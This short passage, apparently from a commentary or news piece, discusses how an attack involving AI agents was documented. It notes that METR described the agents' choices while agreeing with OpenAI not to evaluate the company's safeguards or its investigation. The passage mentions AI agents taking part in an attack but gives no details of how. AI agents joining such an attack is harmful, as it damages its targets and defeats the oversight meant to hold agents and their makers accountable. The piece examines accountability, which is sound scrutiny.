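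That history also needs to include the company. OpenAI and METR agreed that the outside researchers wouldn't assess whether the company's safeguards were effective or how well it investigated the attack. METR could therefore describe the agents' choices vividly, while the public has had to rely largely on OpenAI for an account of the company's own choices. This could make the agents look more responsible for the attack than they were, even if every statement about them is accurate.
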